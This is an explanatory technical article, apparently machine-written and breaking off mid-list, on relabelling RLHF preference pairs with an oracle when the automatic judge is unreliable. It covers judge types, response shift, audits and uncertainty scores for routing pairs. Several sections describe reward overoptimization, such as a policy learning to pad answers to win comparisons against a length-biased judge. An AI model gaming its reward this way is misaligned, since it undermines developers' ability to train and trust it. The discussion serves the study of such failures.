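# Relabelling preference pairs with an oracle where the judge is unreliable

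## Preference pairs, judges and oracles

Developers first pretrain a language model to continue text, then adjust its behaviour using preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a labeller has marked as better. People are too slow and expensive to label every pair, so a cheap automatic labeller, called the judge, usually labels most of them. The judge makes mistakes, and it tends to make more of them on responses unlike those in its own training data. Developers can partly remedy this by relabelling some of the pairs with an oracle, a more expensive labeller whose labels replace the judge's.

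In the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) gives the example of a medical question with two answers, one cautious and one shorter that leaves out a critical caveat. Suppose, for instance, that a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets. Response A explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, with some of these drugs, strain the kidneys, and it suggests asking a pharmacist about the particular tablet. Response B says in one line that ibuprofen is a common painkiller and safe at the normal dose. The labeller picks A.

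The label records only that choice, not how much the labeller valued caution over brevity or how the same person would compare two longer answers. Comparisons are still popular because they are easy to make. Zhao points out that a rater who could not say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 can often say with confidence which of two answers is safer.

### Three kinds of judge

A pointwise reward model takes a prompt and one response and outputs a single number, the reward r. It is typically a language model with one extra layer that turns its internal state into a score. To label a pair, one runs it on each response and compares the scores. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability:

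P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = sigmoid(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5 and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that labellers would choose A about 82 times in 100. Equal scores would give 0.5. Training fits the scores to recorded choices by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the labelled winner. On this pair the loss is 0.20 if the label favours A and 1.70 if it favours B.

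The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves the probability at 0.82, and a different amount could be added for each prompt without changing any of the probabilities. A response with a reward of 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response with a reward of 1 on another. Bradley–Terry also assumes that all responses to a prompt can be placed on a single scale. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can match all three preferences.

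A pairwise preference model does not make that assumption. It takes both responses at once and outputs a probability or a strength of preference. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, put the prompt first and then the two responses, labelled A and B. They take the probability that the model's next token (a word or piece of a word) is "A" as the probability that people prefer A. The order of the responses can bias such a model, so they swap it at random. The extra flexibility requires more computation when there are many responses to compare. Eight responses to one prompt need eight runs of a pointwise model, but a pairwise model needs 28 runs to cover every pair.

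The remaining kind of judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions. Given the prompt, the responses and a set of criteria, it generates text that ends in a verdict, often after long reasoning. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes strong models of this kind as more reliable than reward models on unfamiliar inputs, but too slow to label everything during training because they generate their reasoning one token at a time. A small prompted model can still serve as the faster judge, but a large one more often serves as the oracle.

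### How training uses the labels

The policy, meaning the language model under training, can learn from preference labels by two main routes. In reinforcement learning from a reward, developers first fit a reward model to labelled pairs. The policy then generates fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference).

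KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference model, usually the model from which training started. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalises this movement. The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With the scores above and β = 1, this multiplies the ratio of response A's probability to response B's by about 4.5. With β = 0.5, the factor is about 20.

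Direct preference optimization (DPO) runs this solution backwards. If the optimal policy has that form, one can recover the difference in reward between two responses from the policy's own probabilities, and the rescaling constant cancels because both responses share a prompt. Substituting into Bradley–Terry gives a loss on each pair of −log sigmoid(β × m), where

m = log[π(winner) / π(loser)] − log[π_ref(winner) / π_ref(loser)].

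Here π is the policy's probability and π_ref is the reference model's. DPO raises the odds of the labelled winner relative to the odds under the reference model. The update needs no separate reward model, but a judge may still have to label the pairs beforehand.

In DPO, the size of a pair's gradient is proportional to 1 − sigmoid(β × m), which is largest where the policy most under-ranks the labelled winner. So if the policy has already moved towards the better response but the judge has labelled the worse one as the winner, that pair has a larger effect on training than a correctly labelled pair that the policy has already learned.

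### What an oracle is

The oracle is a more expensive labeller than the judge, and relabelling a pair means replacing the judge's label with the oracle's. The oracle can be a stronger model, a person, or a check against a known answer, such as the solution to an arithmetic problem. Routing means deciding, for each pair, whether the judge or the oracle supplies the label. The natural baseline is judge-only labelling, where the judge labels every pair, and an oracle has to improve on that by enough to justify its cost.

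"Oracle" refers to a role that researchers fill in different ways. For Liu and colleagues, the "preference oracle" is an assumed source of true preference probabilities that can be queried only within a budget. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a common experimental set-up in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for people and a smaller reward model learns to imitate it. A reward model can therefore be the judge in one study and the reference standard in another. The naming is even more confusing for prompted models, since the "strong LLM judge" in the title of the paper by Xu and colleagues serves as the oracle.

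The oracle can still be wrong. Research on selective labelling has mostly assumed an oracle that is always right, according to *Exploiting Counter-Examples for Active Learning with Partial labels* (2023), which lists some exceptions. One exception models a human-like oracle whose labels become noisy on exactly the items where the predictor has low confidence. This is awkward for relabelling, because low-confidence pairs are the obvious ones to send to the oracle.

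The number of errors that relabelling removes or adds depends on the difference between the judge's and the oracle's error rates on the same pairs. If the judge mislabels 40% of 1,000 selected pairs and the oracle would mislabel 15%, relabelling removes a net 250 errors. If the judge had mislabelled only 10%, the same oracle would add a net 50. The oracle's average accuracy on a general benchmark is not enough to determine whether relabelling would remove or add errors.

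### Prompt shift and response shift

An out-of-distribution (OOD) pair is one whose prompt or responses come from a different distribution than those in the judge's training data. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, define prompt shift as a change in the distribution of prompts, which they produce by training on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles. In response shift, the prompts come from the same distribution but the responses come from a different source. They produce this by keeping the prompts of an existing dataset and having other language models write new responses.

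Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put both shifts into one bound. Their result concerns a pointwise reward model with scores between 0 and 1, and it limits how far the policy's average score can lie from its true average reward:

gap ≤ C_prompt × C_policy × (root-mean-square error of the reward model on its training distribution).

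Each C measures a mismatch and equals 1 when there is none. C_prompt stays constant during training because it depends only on which prompts people use, but C_policy can grow with every update because it depends on the policy's current parameters.

Suppose a certain style of answer makes up 1% of the responses in the reward model's training data but 50% of the responses from the trained policy, and nothing else has changed, including the prompts. C_policy is then the square root of 0.5²/0.01 + 0.5²/0.99, or about 5. A reward model with a typical error of 0.05 on its own data could therefore misjudge the policy's average reward by up to 0.25. The real error may be far smaller, but a judge with good accuracy on its own test set can be a poor guide to a policy whose responses have shifted. In practice, response shift may also be more harmful than prompt shift, as LeVine, Pikus and colleagues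 (2023) found for one small reward model in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*.

Training the policy almost inevitably produces response shift. Developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers, sample pairs of responses from it, collect human labels on the pairs and fit the reward model, all before reinforcement learning begins. The reward model's training responses therefore all come from the starting policy. After the first update, the policy's responses generally come from a different distribution.

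Collecting more labels on the old responses does not fix this. Ackermann and colleagues show that even with unlimited data from the starting policy, the reward model that fits those responses best is generally not the one that fits the current policy's responses best. Their argument assumes that the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, which seems safe. They consider sampling new responses and asking people to compare them, but set this aside as costly and slow, and reweight the old labels instead. Relabelling with an oracle incurs the same expense and delay, but only for some of the pairs.

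Updates to the policy also raise the probability of whatever the judge scores highly, including responses it scores too highly. Liu and colleagues use length as an example. If 80% of the winning responses in the training data are the longer ones, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. A policy trained against such a judge can learn to pad its answers, and the padded answers then win comparisons they should lose.

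DPO on a fixed set of pairs avoids part of this, because the responses do not change as the policy learns. Response shift can still exist from the start if the judge learned from one model's responses and then labels another's.

### Two sources of uncertainty

A judge may give a pair a probability near 0.5 for either of two reasons, and an oracle helps with only one of them, epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data. For example, a judge trained on everyday conversation may have no good basis for choosing between two computer programs, one of which crashes on an empty input. But anyone can find the right label by running both programs on an empty input.

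Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the preference itself. Reasonable readers may split evenly between two correct explanations of inflation, one three sentences long and the other three paragraphs. A stronger oracle will still pick one, but its choice will be close to random or will reflect the oracle's own preference. Xu and colleagues therefore route pairs by a measure of epistemic uncertainty alone. Neither kind of uncertainty is the same as unfamiliarity in the everyday sense. For example, people can disagree about a pair even when the judge's training data covers it well.

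Aleatoric uncertainty is not always harmless noise. Zhao warns that a majority label can hide serious harm to a minority. In such cases, a more capable labeller does not settle whose preferences should count.

### The link to active learning

Active learning is the old machine learning problem of choosing which items should get an expensive label. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) states the key idea that an algorithm can reach greater accuracy with fewer labels if it can choose its training data. The learner picks unlabelled items, and an oracle, such as a human annotator, labels them. An early extension to reward models appears in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which names distributional shift as a problem for them and suggests detecting out-of-distribution inputs in order to defer to a human operator.

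Relabelling differs from the textbook setting in one respect that matters for every later choice. An item that an active learner passes over usually stays unlabelled. A preference pair that nobody sends to the oracle keeps the judge's label, right or wrong, and goes into training with it. The pairs left behind therefore need checking too, which is why the procedure ends with an audit:

1. **Test** the judge on responses like those it will have to label.
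2. **Score** each pair for how likely the judge is to be wrong and the oracle to help.
3. **Choose** an oracle that is more accurate than the judge on those pairs.
4. **Budget** the number of oracle labels.
5. **Relabel** the selected pairs.
6. **Retrain** the policy on the corrected labels, and the judge too where that pays.
7. **Audit** a random sample of pairs, whatever their scores, to estimate the errors that remain.

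## Testing where a judge fails on new responses

A judge's published accuracy is an average over someone else's prompts and responses, and it can hide large differences between kinds of task. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, both written by the same language model. One reward model, InternLM2-7B-Reward, had a mean accuracy of 60% over five kinds of task, but it picked the correct response in 73% of pairs on competition mathematics and in only 44% on short programming tasks, where guessing would get 50%.

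Before buying labels in bulk, a developer can find weak spots like this with a small audit on the policy's own responses.

### The audit

1. Sample prompts from those the policy will train on, generate responses with the current policy, and pair them the way training will pair them.
2. Run the judge on every pair in both response orders.
3. Send a random sample of the pairs to the oracle, without the judge's verdict.
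4. Compare the judge's accuracy across strata, such as prompt topic, response length or policy checkpoint, and with its accuracy on pairs like its training data.

The pairing rule in step 1 matters because an audit of randomly paired responses could miss many of the errors that reach training. To build DPO data, Frick and colleagues had each reward model score 16 responses to a prompt and made the top-scoring one the winner. The top scorer of 16 is often a response that the judge overrates.

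Step 2 needs no oracle. Suppose a pairwise judge is right in both orders on 60 of 100 pairs, wrong in both orders on 15, and changes its verdict on the other 25 when the responses swap places. If the order were random, its accuracy would be about 72.5%, but a quarter of its labels would depend on which response came first. Consistent accuracy counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders, so this judge scores 60%. A judge that guesses at random each time would score 25%, and one that always picks the first response would score zero. A pointwise reward model can skip this step because it scores each response separately.

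The sample in step 3 has to be random. If the developer picks pairs by a selection score, the judge's accuracy on them can't be used to estimate its accuracy on the rest. Oracle errors also distort the measured accuracy. If a judge is right 75% of the time, and an oracle is right 90% of the time and errs independently, they will agree on only 70% of pairs. If they share a bias, such as one toward long answers, they will agree more often and the judge will look more accurate than it is.

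### How many pairs to label

For a judge with accuracy p on n independently sampled pairs, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

At 75% accuracy, the 95% margin of error with 400 pairs is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 400) = 0.042, or about plus or minus 4 points. The margin is about 8.5 points with 100 pairs and about 2 points with 1,600. Using one pair per prompt is best, because errors on the same prompt tend to occur together, which would make the calculated margin too narrow.

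Four hundred pairs are enough for one overall figure but not for many strata. Eight equal strata would have 50 pairs each, with a margin of about 12 points. Comparisons are also less precise than single figures, so the difference between two strata of 400 pairs each has a margin of about 6 points. A developer needs about 1,250 pairs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 70%. It helps to fix a few strata in advance, because someone who looks through 20 afterwards should expect about one to fall outside its margin by chance.

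A further experiment by Frick and colleagues supports spending the extra labels on the weak strata. They used nine reward models to label DPO data for the same 8-billion-parameter policy, then collected 12,190 blind human votes on the resulting policies and a few unmodified ones. A judge's accuracy on individual pairs was the best predictor of how people rated the policy trained on its labels. How well the judge ranked whole models against each other had almost no predictive value. Accuracy in a judge's weaker categories predicted human ratings better than its average accuracy did, with the correlation peaking at 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a judge's weakness in any one domain during training. With only nine judges, though, the 95% interval around that correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.96.

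### Judges trained on older models' responses

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of judges on newer responses. It divided open models into weak and strong generators by how often they answered a question correctly in one attempt. On DeepScaleR, which has 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, the weak generators solved 17–26% of problems and the strong ones 42–50%. The second dataset, MMLU-Pro, has multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. Every question in both datasets has a known answer, which serves as the oracle. Each pair had one correct and one incorrect response from the same generator, so a judge could not succeed by recognising a better model's style.

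They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B as pairwise judges. GPT-4o wrote explanations that ended in verdicts, and they checked the verdicts against the known answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the judge to imitate the explanations with correct verdicts. DPO, applied here to the judge rather than to a policy, trained it to prefer those explanations to ones with wrong verdicts. A third recipe combined the two losses. The table gives consistent accuracy, in per cent, on DeepScaleR questions that the judges had not seen in training.

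| Judge | Recipe | Trained on weak, tested on weak | Trained on weak, tested on strong | Trained on strong, tested on strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 46.1 | 41.9 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 39.4 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT+DPO | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | 45.9 | 41.9 | 43.9 |
| Ministral-8B | DPO | 56.4 | 54.9 | 59.2 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT+DPO | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.9 |
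| Mistral-24B | SFT | 47.5 | 46.6 | 47.7 |
| Mistral-24B | DPO | 68.6 | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT+DPO | 71.4 | 65.2 | 71.1 |

All nine judges trained on weak responses did worse on strong ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Each test set had 2,500 pairs, so the margin on a difference between two of them is nearly 3 points and the smallest drops could be noise. Retraining on strong responses raised accuracy on strong responses in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. (The text of the paper credits the largest gain to Mistral-24B with DPO, but in the accuracy figures it belongs to Ministral-8B with the combined recipe.)

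The drop is weaker evidence of response shift than it seems. Singh and colleagues also ran the three models as judges without any training, and these too scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on the strong responses. The average drop was about 3.5 points for the untrained judges and 3.6 for the trained ones. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the untrained judges scored only 28–41%, not far above guessing. Still, their similarity makes it hard to blame the whole drop on unfamiliarity. Strong models' mistakes may simply be harder to spot.

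The retraining gain, which averages about 4 points, does not have this problem because both judges are tested on the same pairs. A developer who audits a judge and finds lower accuracy on new responses should likewise test a second judge on the same pairs before concluding that the first is out of date.

The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, where the two judges tested, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on strong responses and gained 1.3 to 4.4 points from retraining. Retraining did little harm to performance on older responses. When labelling weak responses on DeepScaleR, judges trained on strong responses scored between 3.3 points below and 2.1 points above judges trained on weak responses.

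Singh and colleagues then tried an update that takes less compute, with DPO on DeepScaleR only. They took the judges already trained on weak responses and trained them for one more pass on strong ones. Accuracy on strong responses rose from 33.9% to 37.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 65.4% to 66.1% for Mistral-24B, and did not change for Ministral-8B. All three stayed 3.7 to 4.3 points below the judges trained from scratch on strong responses. Singh and colleagues conclude that the benefit of retraining from scratch "largely disappears", but their accuracy figures contradict this. The extra pass was much shorter than training from scratch, at about 1,000 update steps against 2,800, so a longer one might have done better.

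The difference in accuracy between weak and strong responses shrank for all three judges. For Ministral-8B, it shrank only because accuracy on weak responses fell from 56.4% to 55.3%. Reporting only the difference would make this decline look like an improvement.

Singh and colleagues also tested judges on new responses to two sets of questions, one from the judge's training set and one outside it. On DeepScaleR, 17 of 18 trained judges were less accurate on the unseen questions, by 2.1 to 10.2 points, and Mistral-24B had the largest losses. On MMLU-Pro the losses were 1.2 to 4.5 points. The untrained models' scores on the two sets differed by at most 1.7 points, so the unseen questions were not much harder. They also came from the same pool as the training questions, so these losses appear even without prompt shift. An audit that reuses prompts from the judge's training data will therefore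 overstate the judge's accuracy on the prompts the policy will be given.

These results cover mathematics and multiple-choice questions, which have a right answer, so preferences about tone or helpfulness need a different test. Singh and colleagues also had to discard questions that a generator always or never solved, which left mostly questions of medium difficulty for each generator.

### Judges trained on weak labels

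Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on reward models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, using three datasets of preferences about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained a small reward model, the weak teacher, on half of a dataset with its original labels. The teacher then relabelled the other half, and they trained a larger, 8-billion-parameter student on those labels alone. As a "strong ceiling", they trained the same larger model on the original labels. They tested every model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on the other two datasets in its group, from which it had seen no examples.

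The table gives the percentage accuracy of the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, measured against each test dataset's own labels. The naive student learned from the teacher's labels with the ordinary loss. ANCHOR is a regularizer that Le and colleagues propose.

| Model | HelpSteer3 (own dataset) | UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 74.0 | 63.9 | 53.0 |
| Naive student | 75.7 | 68.7 | 54.4 |
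| Student with ANCHOR | 77.6 | 71.8 | 61.2 |
| Strong ceiling | 79.3 | 73.5 | 61.0 |

On HelpSteer3, the dataset it was trained on, the naive student is more accurate than its teacher and within 4 points of the strong ceiling, which was trained on the original labels. On Anthropic Helpful, the student is barely better than chance and 18 points below a Llama model of the same size trained on that dataset's own labels, which reaches 72.6%. Training on HelpSteer3's original labels would have recovered less than 7 of those 18 points, since the strong ceiling also reaches only 61%.

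Across both model families (Llama and Qwen) and all six datasets, naive students fell an average of 1.0 point short of a strong model on their own dataset. On other datasets, they fell 6.4 points short of a strong model trained there. The weak labels accounted for 1.15 of those points. The other 5.2 or so remained even when the student trained on the original labels, because it hadn't trained on the new kind of pair. The title's word "fail" is a little strong, since the naive student matched or beat its teacher in 23 of the 24 tests on other datasets.

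ANCHOR cut the average loss due to weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23 without improving any labels. During training, it keeps a frozen copy of the original language model and adds a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the squared distance between the student's and the copy's internal states on the response. The student can still learn the teacher's preferences, but the penalty discourages it from drifting far from the general-purpose features it started with. Training took about 14% longer in the run that Le and colleagues timed. ANCHOR did not reduce the 5.2 points. It also failed in one case, where a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful against its teacher's 59.4%, though the strong ceiling was also below the teacher in that case.

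The split suggests that more accurate labels on the judge's old pairs would fix the smaller part of the problem, and that oracle labels should mostly go to pairs like the new ones. However, some of the larger part, 5.2 points, may come from the datasets disagreeing about what makes a response better, which a more accurate labeller would not fix. HelpSteer3 has graded preferences from several human annotators, whereas UltraFeedback takes its labels from GPT-4 evaluations. The datasets also differ in prompts and response length.

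### When the policy trains against the judge

An audit done before training can go out of date as the policy's responses shift. The classic experiment on this is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. With a "gold" reward model in place of people, they optimized a policy against a proxy reward model trained on its labels and tracked the policy's gold reward, which rose at first and later declined. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the formula for gold reward is

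R(d) = d × (α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the proxy's size and the amount of preference data. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α/β were 3, gold reward would peak at a KL of about 55 and be back to its starting value at about 400.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model. The formula fit well when win rates judged by GPT-4 replaced gold reward, but a simple quadratic in d fit about as well, so the exact form is not settled.

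Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of preference data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in gold reward grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. This suggests that the KL worth allowing rises with log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of it. Extra labels therefore help little, but the theory assumes that nobody uses information about the rewards to choose the pairs. It does not cover pairs that a developer picks because the judge is probably wrong about them.

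Optimizing against a flawed proxy does not always make true quality decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is too high by the same constant on every response, which does no harm because the ranking stays the same. The damage depends on whether the errors favour the responses that optimization makes more common. True quality can also fail to improve from the start. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of models trained for legal reasoning, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 reward calls while the true reward stayed near zero.

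In a run like that one, the judge's scores would rise steadily. A developer can only catch the problem with labels from outside the judge, so they need to repeat the audit on fresh responses as the policy changes. Auditing 400 pairs at each of five checkpoints would take 2,000 oracle labels.

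## Scoring pairs to decide which the oracle should label

An audit estimates how often the judge is wrong on new responses, but it doesn't show which of the remaining labels are wrong. To choose which pairs the oracle should label, a developer computes a selection score for every pair and ranks the pairs by it. The ideal score would be the oracle's chance of labelling the pair correctly minus the judge's chance. Nobody knows those chances in advance, so developers use substitutes computed from the judge.

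Researchers often measure a substitute score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the score rates a randomly chosen error by the judge as more uncertain than a randomly chosen correct verdict. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and random numbers have 0.5. AUROC measures only how well the score finds the judge's errors. The ideal score would also account for whether the oracle can correct them, since the oracle may do no better than the judge on those pairs.

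### Judge margin

The simplest score is the judge's margin. For a pointwise reward model it is |r(y₁) − r(y₂)|, and for a pairwise model it is |g|, where g is the logit, the number that the sigmoid turns into a probability. The oracle labels the pairs with the smallest margins first.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, rescale the margin to a confidence between 0 and 1:

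C = 2 × (sigmoid(margin) − 0.5).

The two ibuprofen answers, with rewards of 2.0 and 0.5, have a margin of 1.5 and a confidence of 0.64. One could also score pairs by the winner's probability or the entropy of the verdict. All of these scores put the pairs in the same order of uncertainty, because each depends only on the margin and either always rises or always falls as the margin grows.

The margin takes no extra work to obtain, and it carries information about label quality. Afzali and colleagues used models with 125 million and 500 million parameters to label pairs from a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Policies trained on only the 30% of pairs with the largest margins did better than policies trained on all of them. Afzali and colleagues didn't relabel the low-margin pairs, and their final method gives those pairs less weight in training.

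The margin has two weaknesses as a selection score. A small margin doesn't show whether the uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric, and a large margin may favour the wrong answer. For example, a reward model that has learned to reward length will give a large margin to a padded answer on any subject, including those absent from its training data.

### Inconsistency when the responses are swapped

The audit already runs the judge in both response orders, and Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, turn the two results into a score. Let p₁ be the judge's probability for response A when A comes first, and p₂ its probability for the same response when A comes second. The score is the entropy of their average:

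p̄ = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

s = −[p̄ log p̄ + (1 − p̄) log(1 − p̄)].

Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.95 when A is shown first and 0.25 when it is shown second. The average is 0.60 and the score is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69, so the pair ranks as very uncertain. The first order alone would have given a score of 0.20, and the judge's label would have looked safe to keep. A judge that gives A 0.62 and then 0.58 also averages 0.60 and gets the same score. The two cases differ in |p₁ − p₂|, which is 0.70 for the first and 0.04 for the second.

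Badshah and colleagues tested this score with four prompted judges of 7 to 70 billion parameters on three benchmarks, using the benchmarks' human preference labels as the reference. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four judges. Verbalized confidence is a number the judge outputs when prompted to rate its confidence, and swap agreement records only whether the two verdicts match.

| Score | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
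|---|---|---|---|
| Probability from one order | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Swap agreement | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Entropy of the averaged probability | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Swap agreement alone never beat the probability from a single order. It has only two values, so it can't rank the pairs within either group. Averaging the probabilities helped in all twelve combinations of judge and benchmark, by 0.001 to 0.073. Verbalized confidence was useless for ranking. Badshah and colleagues removed tied pairs before testing. This probably makes all the uncertainty scores look better than they would on ordinary data, where some small margins come from real ties.

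Scoring a pair this way requires a second run of the judge and access to its token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide. The second run also improves the label. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.7% to 80.7% when its verdict came from the averaged probability.

Swapping the answers exposes only errors that depend on their order, so a judge that always prefers the longer answer will pass the test. The score also applies only to pairwise judges.

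### Ensemble disagreement

Another approach is to train several judges and see where they disagree. If member k of an ensemble of K reward models gives the pair a difference d_k = r_k(y₁) − r_k(y₂), the score is the standard deviation of those differences:

u = √[Σ (d_k − d̄)² / (K − 1)], where d̄ is their mean.

Suppose three ensemble members give differences of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 for one pair, and 0, 1.5 and 3 for another. The average judge's margin is 1.5 for both pairs, but the disagreement is 0.1 for the first and 1.5 for the second, so the ensemble score separates them. Members trained on the same data should agree where the data determine the answer and disagree where they don't, so disagreement should track epistemic uncertainty.

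A full ensemble of K judges takes K times as much compute to train and run as a single judge. Lighter versions share most of the network. Some train several small output layers on top of one model, and others train several sets of low-rank adapters, which are small additions to a model's weights. Monte Carlo dropout uses a single model and runs it repeatedly with random parts switched off.

Ensemble members that share training data share its biases. For example, they may all learn to prefer longer answers and agree confidently that a padded answer is better. A small ensemble also gives a noisy standard deviation. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan et al., 2024) used three members and took the largest gap between any two as the score.

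### Why the score should belong to a pair

Lou and colleagues measure disagreement on each response separately, as does the ensemble score in *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models. This can be badly misleading for models trained on comparisons. Suppose one ensemble member gives two responses 2.0 and 0.5, and another gives them 12.0 and 10.5. Both score the first response 1.5 higher, so they predict the same probability that it is preferred. Yet their scores for each response have a standard deviation of about 7, which would look like extreme uncertainty.

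Adding the same amount s(x) to the rewards of all responses to a prompt x doesn't change any preference label. Even unlimited comparisons therefore can't determine s(x), so uncertainty about a single reward includes uncertainty about a quantity that has no effect on the labels. Xu and colleagues score pairs for this reason, since s(x) cancels from the difference between two rewards. Lou and colleagues avoid the problem by training their models on absolute ratings of each response, which fix the scale.

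*RewardUQ* instead adds a penalty proportional to (r(y₁) + r(y₂))² to the training loss. The penalty pulls the two rewards towards opposite sides of zero, which discourages each ensemble member from drifting to its own offset. A developer who already has an ensemble can get the same protection without retraining by taking the difference between the two rewards within each member before comparing members.

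### Energy

Energy comes from research on image classifiers. A classifier with K classes outputs K logits f₁ to f_K, and its softmax function turns them into probabilities. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an input as

E = −T log(Σ exp(f_k / T)),

where T is a temperature, usually 1. Higher energy is meant to indicate a less familiar input. In one example, a classifier trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave a confidence of 1.0 to a familiar image and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number, which belonged to none of its classes. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11, so they separated two images that the confidences did not.

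Averaged over six datasets, the classifier wrongly accepted 33% of unfamiliar images using energy and 51% using softmax confidence, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. Energy raised AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9% on average, and lowered it on two of the six.

Whether energy can help a preference judge depends on how many numbers the judge outputs. A typical pairwise judge has one logit g. Treating it as a classifier with two classes means giving the first response the logit g/2 and the second −g/2, since their difference is then g. With these values,

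E = −T log(e^(g/2T) + e^(−g/2T)) = −T log(2 cosh(g/2T)).

The hyperbolic cosine, cosh, has the same value for g and −g and grows with |g|, so energy is highest at g = 0 and falls as the margin increases. At T = 1, a tie has an energy of −0.69, and a logit of 1.5 or −1.5 gives −0.95. Sending the oracle the highest-energy pairs therefore selects the same pairs as sending those with the smallest margins, at every budget and temperature.

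Energy adds something only when the logits' overall level can vary. For two free logits with mean m and difference d, the formula becomes

E = −m − T log(2 cosh(d/2T)).

Logits of 5.0 and 3.5 give an energy of −5.20, while logits of 1.0 and −0.5 give −1.20. Both pairs have a margin of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82. A prompted language model's logits can vary in this way because it computes separate ones for the tokens "A" and "B".

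The level m is free to vary, but it isn't necessarily informative. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, but the standard loss doesn't change if every logit rises by the same amount, so the loss itself doesn't fix m. Using a pointwise model's two rewards as the logits would therefore be a mistake. The level m would then include the arbitrary prompt term s(x), and the score could send pairs to the oracle because of their prompts' offsets.

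Liu and colleagues also fine-tune the classifier with a penalty that lowers the energy of familiar examples and raises that of unfamiliar ones. This cut the share of wrongly accepted images to 3.3%, but the fine-tuning requires a collection of unfamiliar examples. A developer could use unlabelled responses from the current policy, though these results are for images and don't show whether the method works on preference pairs.

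### Distance from the training data

A more direct approach measures how far a pair lies from the judge's training data. Raw text has no convenient measure of distance, so these scores use the judge's hidden state, the list of numbers from which it computes its verdict. One option is the distance to the k-th nearest training example, which *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists among the standard scores. Computing this distance requires storing and searching the hidden states of the training set.

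Xu and colleagues instead use a spectral-normalized Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives each prediction a variance, which grows with distance from the data. The full calculation would compare each new pair with every training pair, so they use an approximation with a fixed cost:

1. **Hidden state.** The judge reads the prompt and both responses as one sequence, and its hidden state at the last token is h, a list of 4,096 numbers. Spectral normalization limits how much a layer can stretch the distances between its inputs. Xu and colleagues apply it only in the last block of the network.
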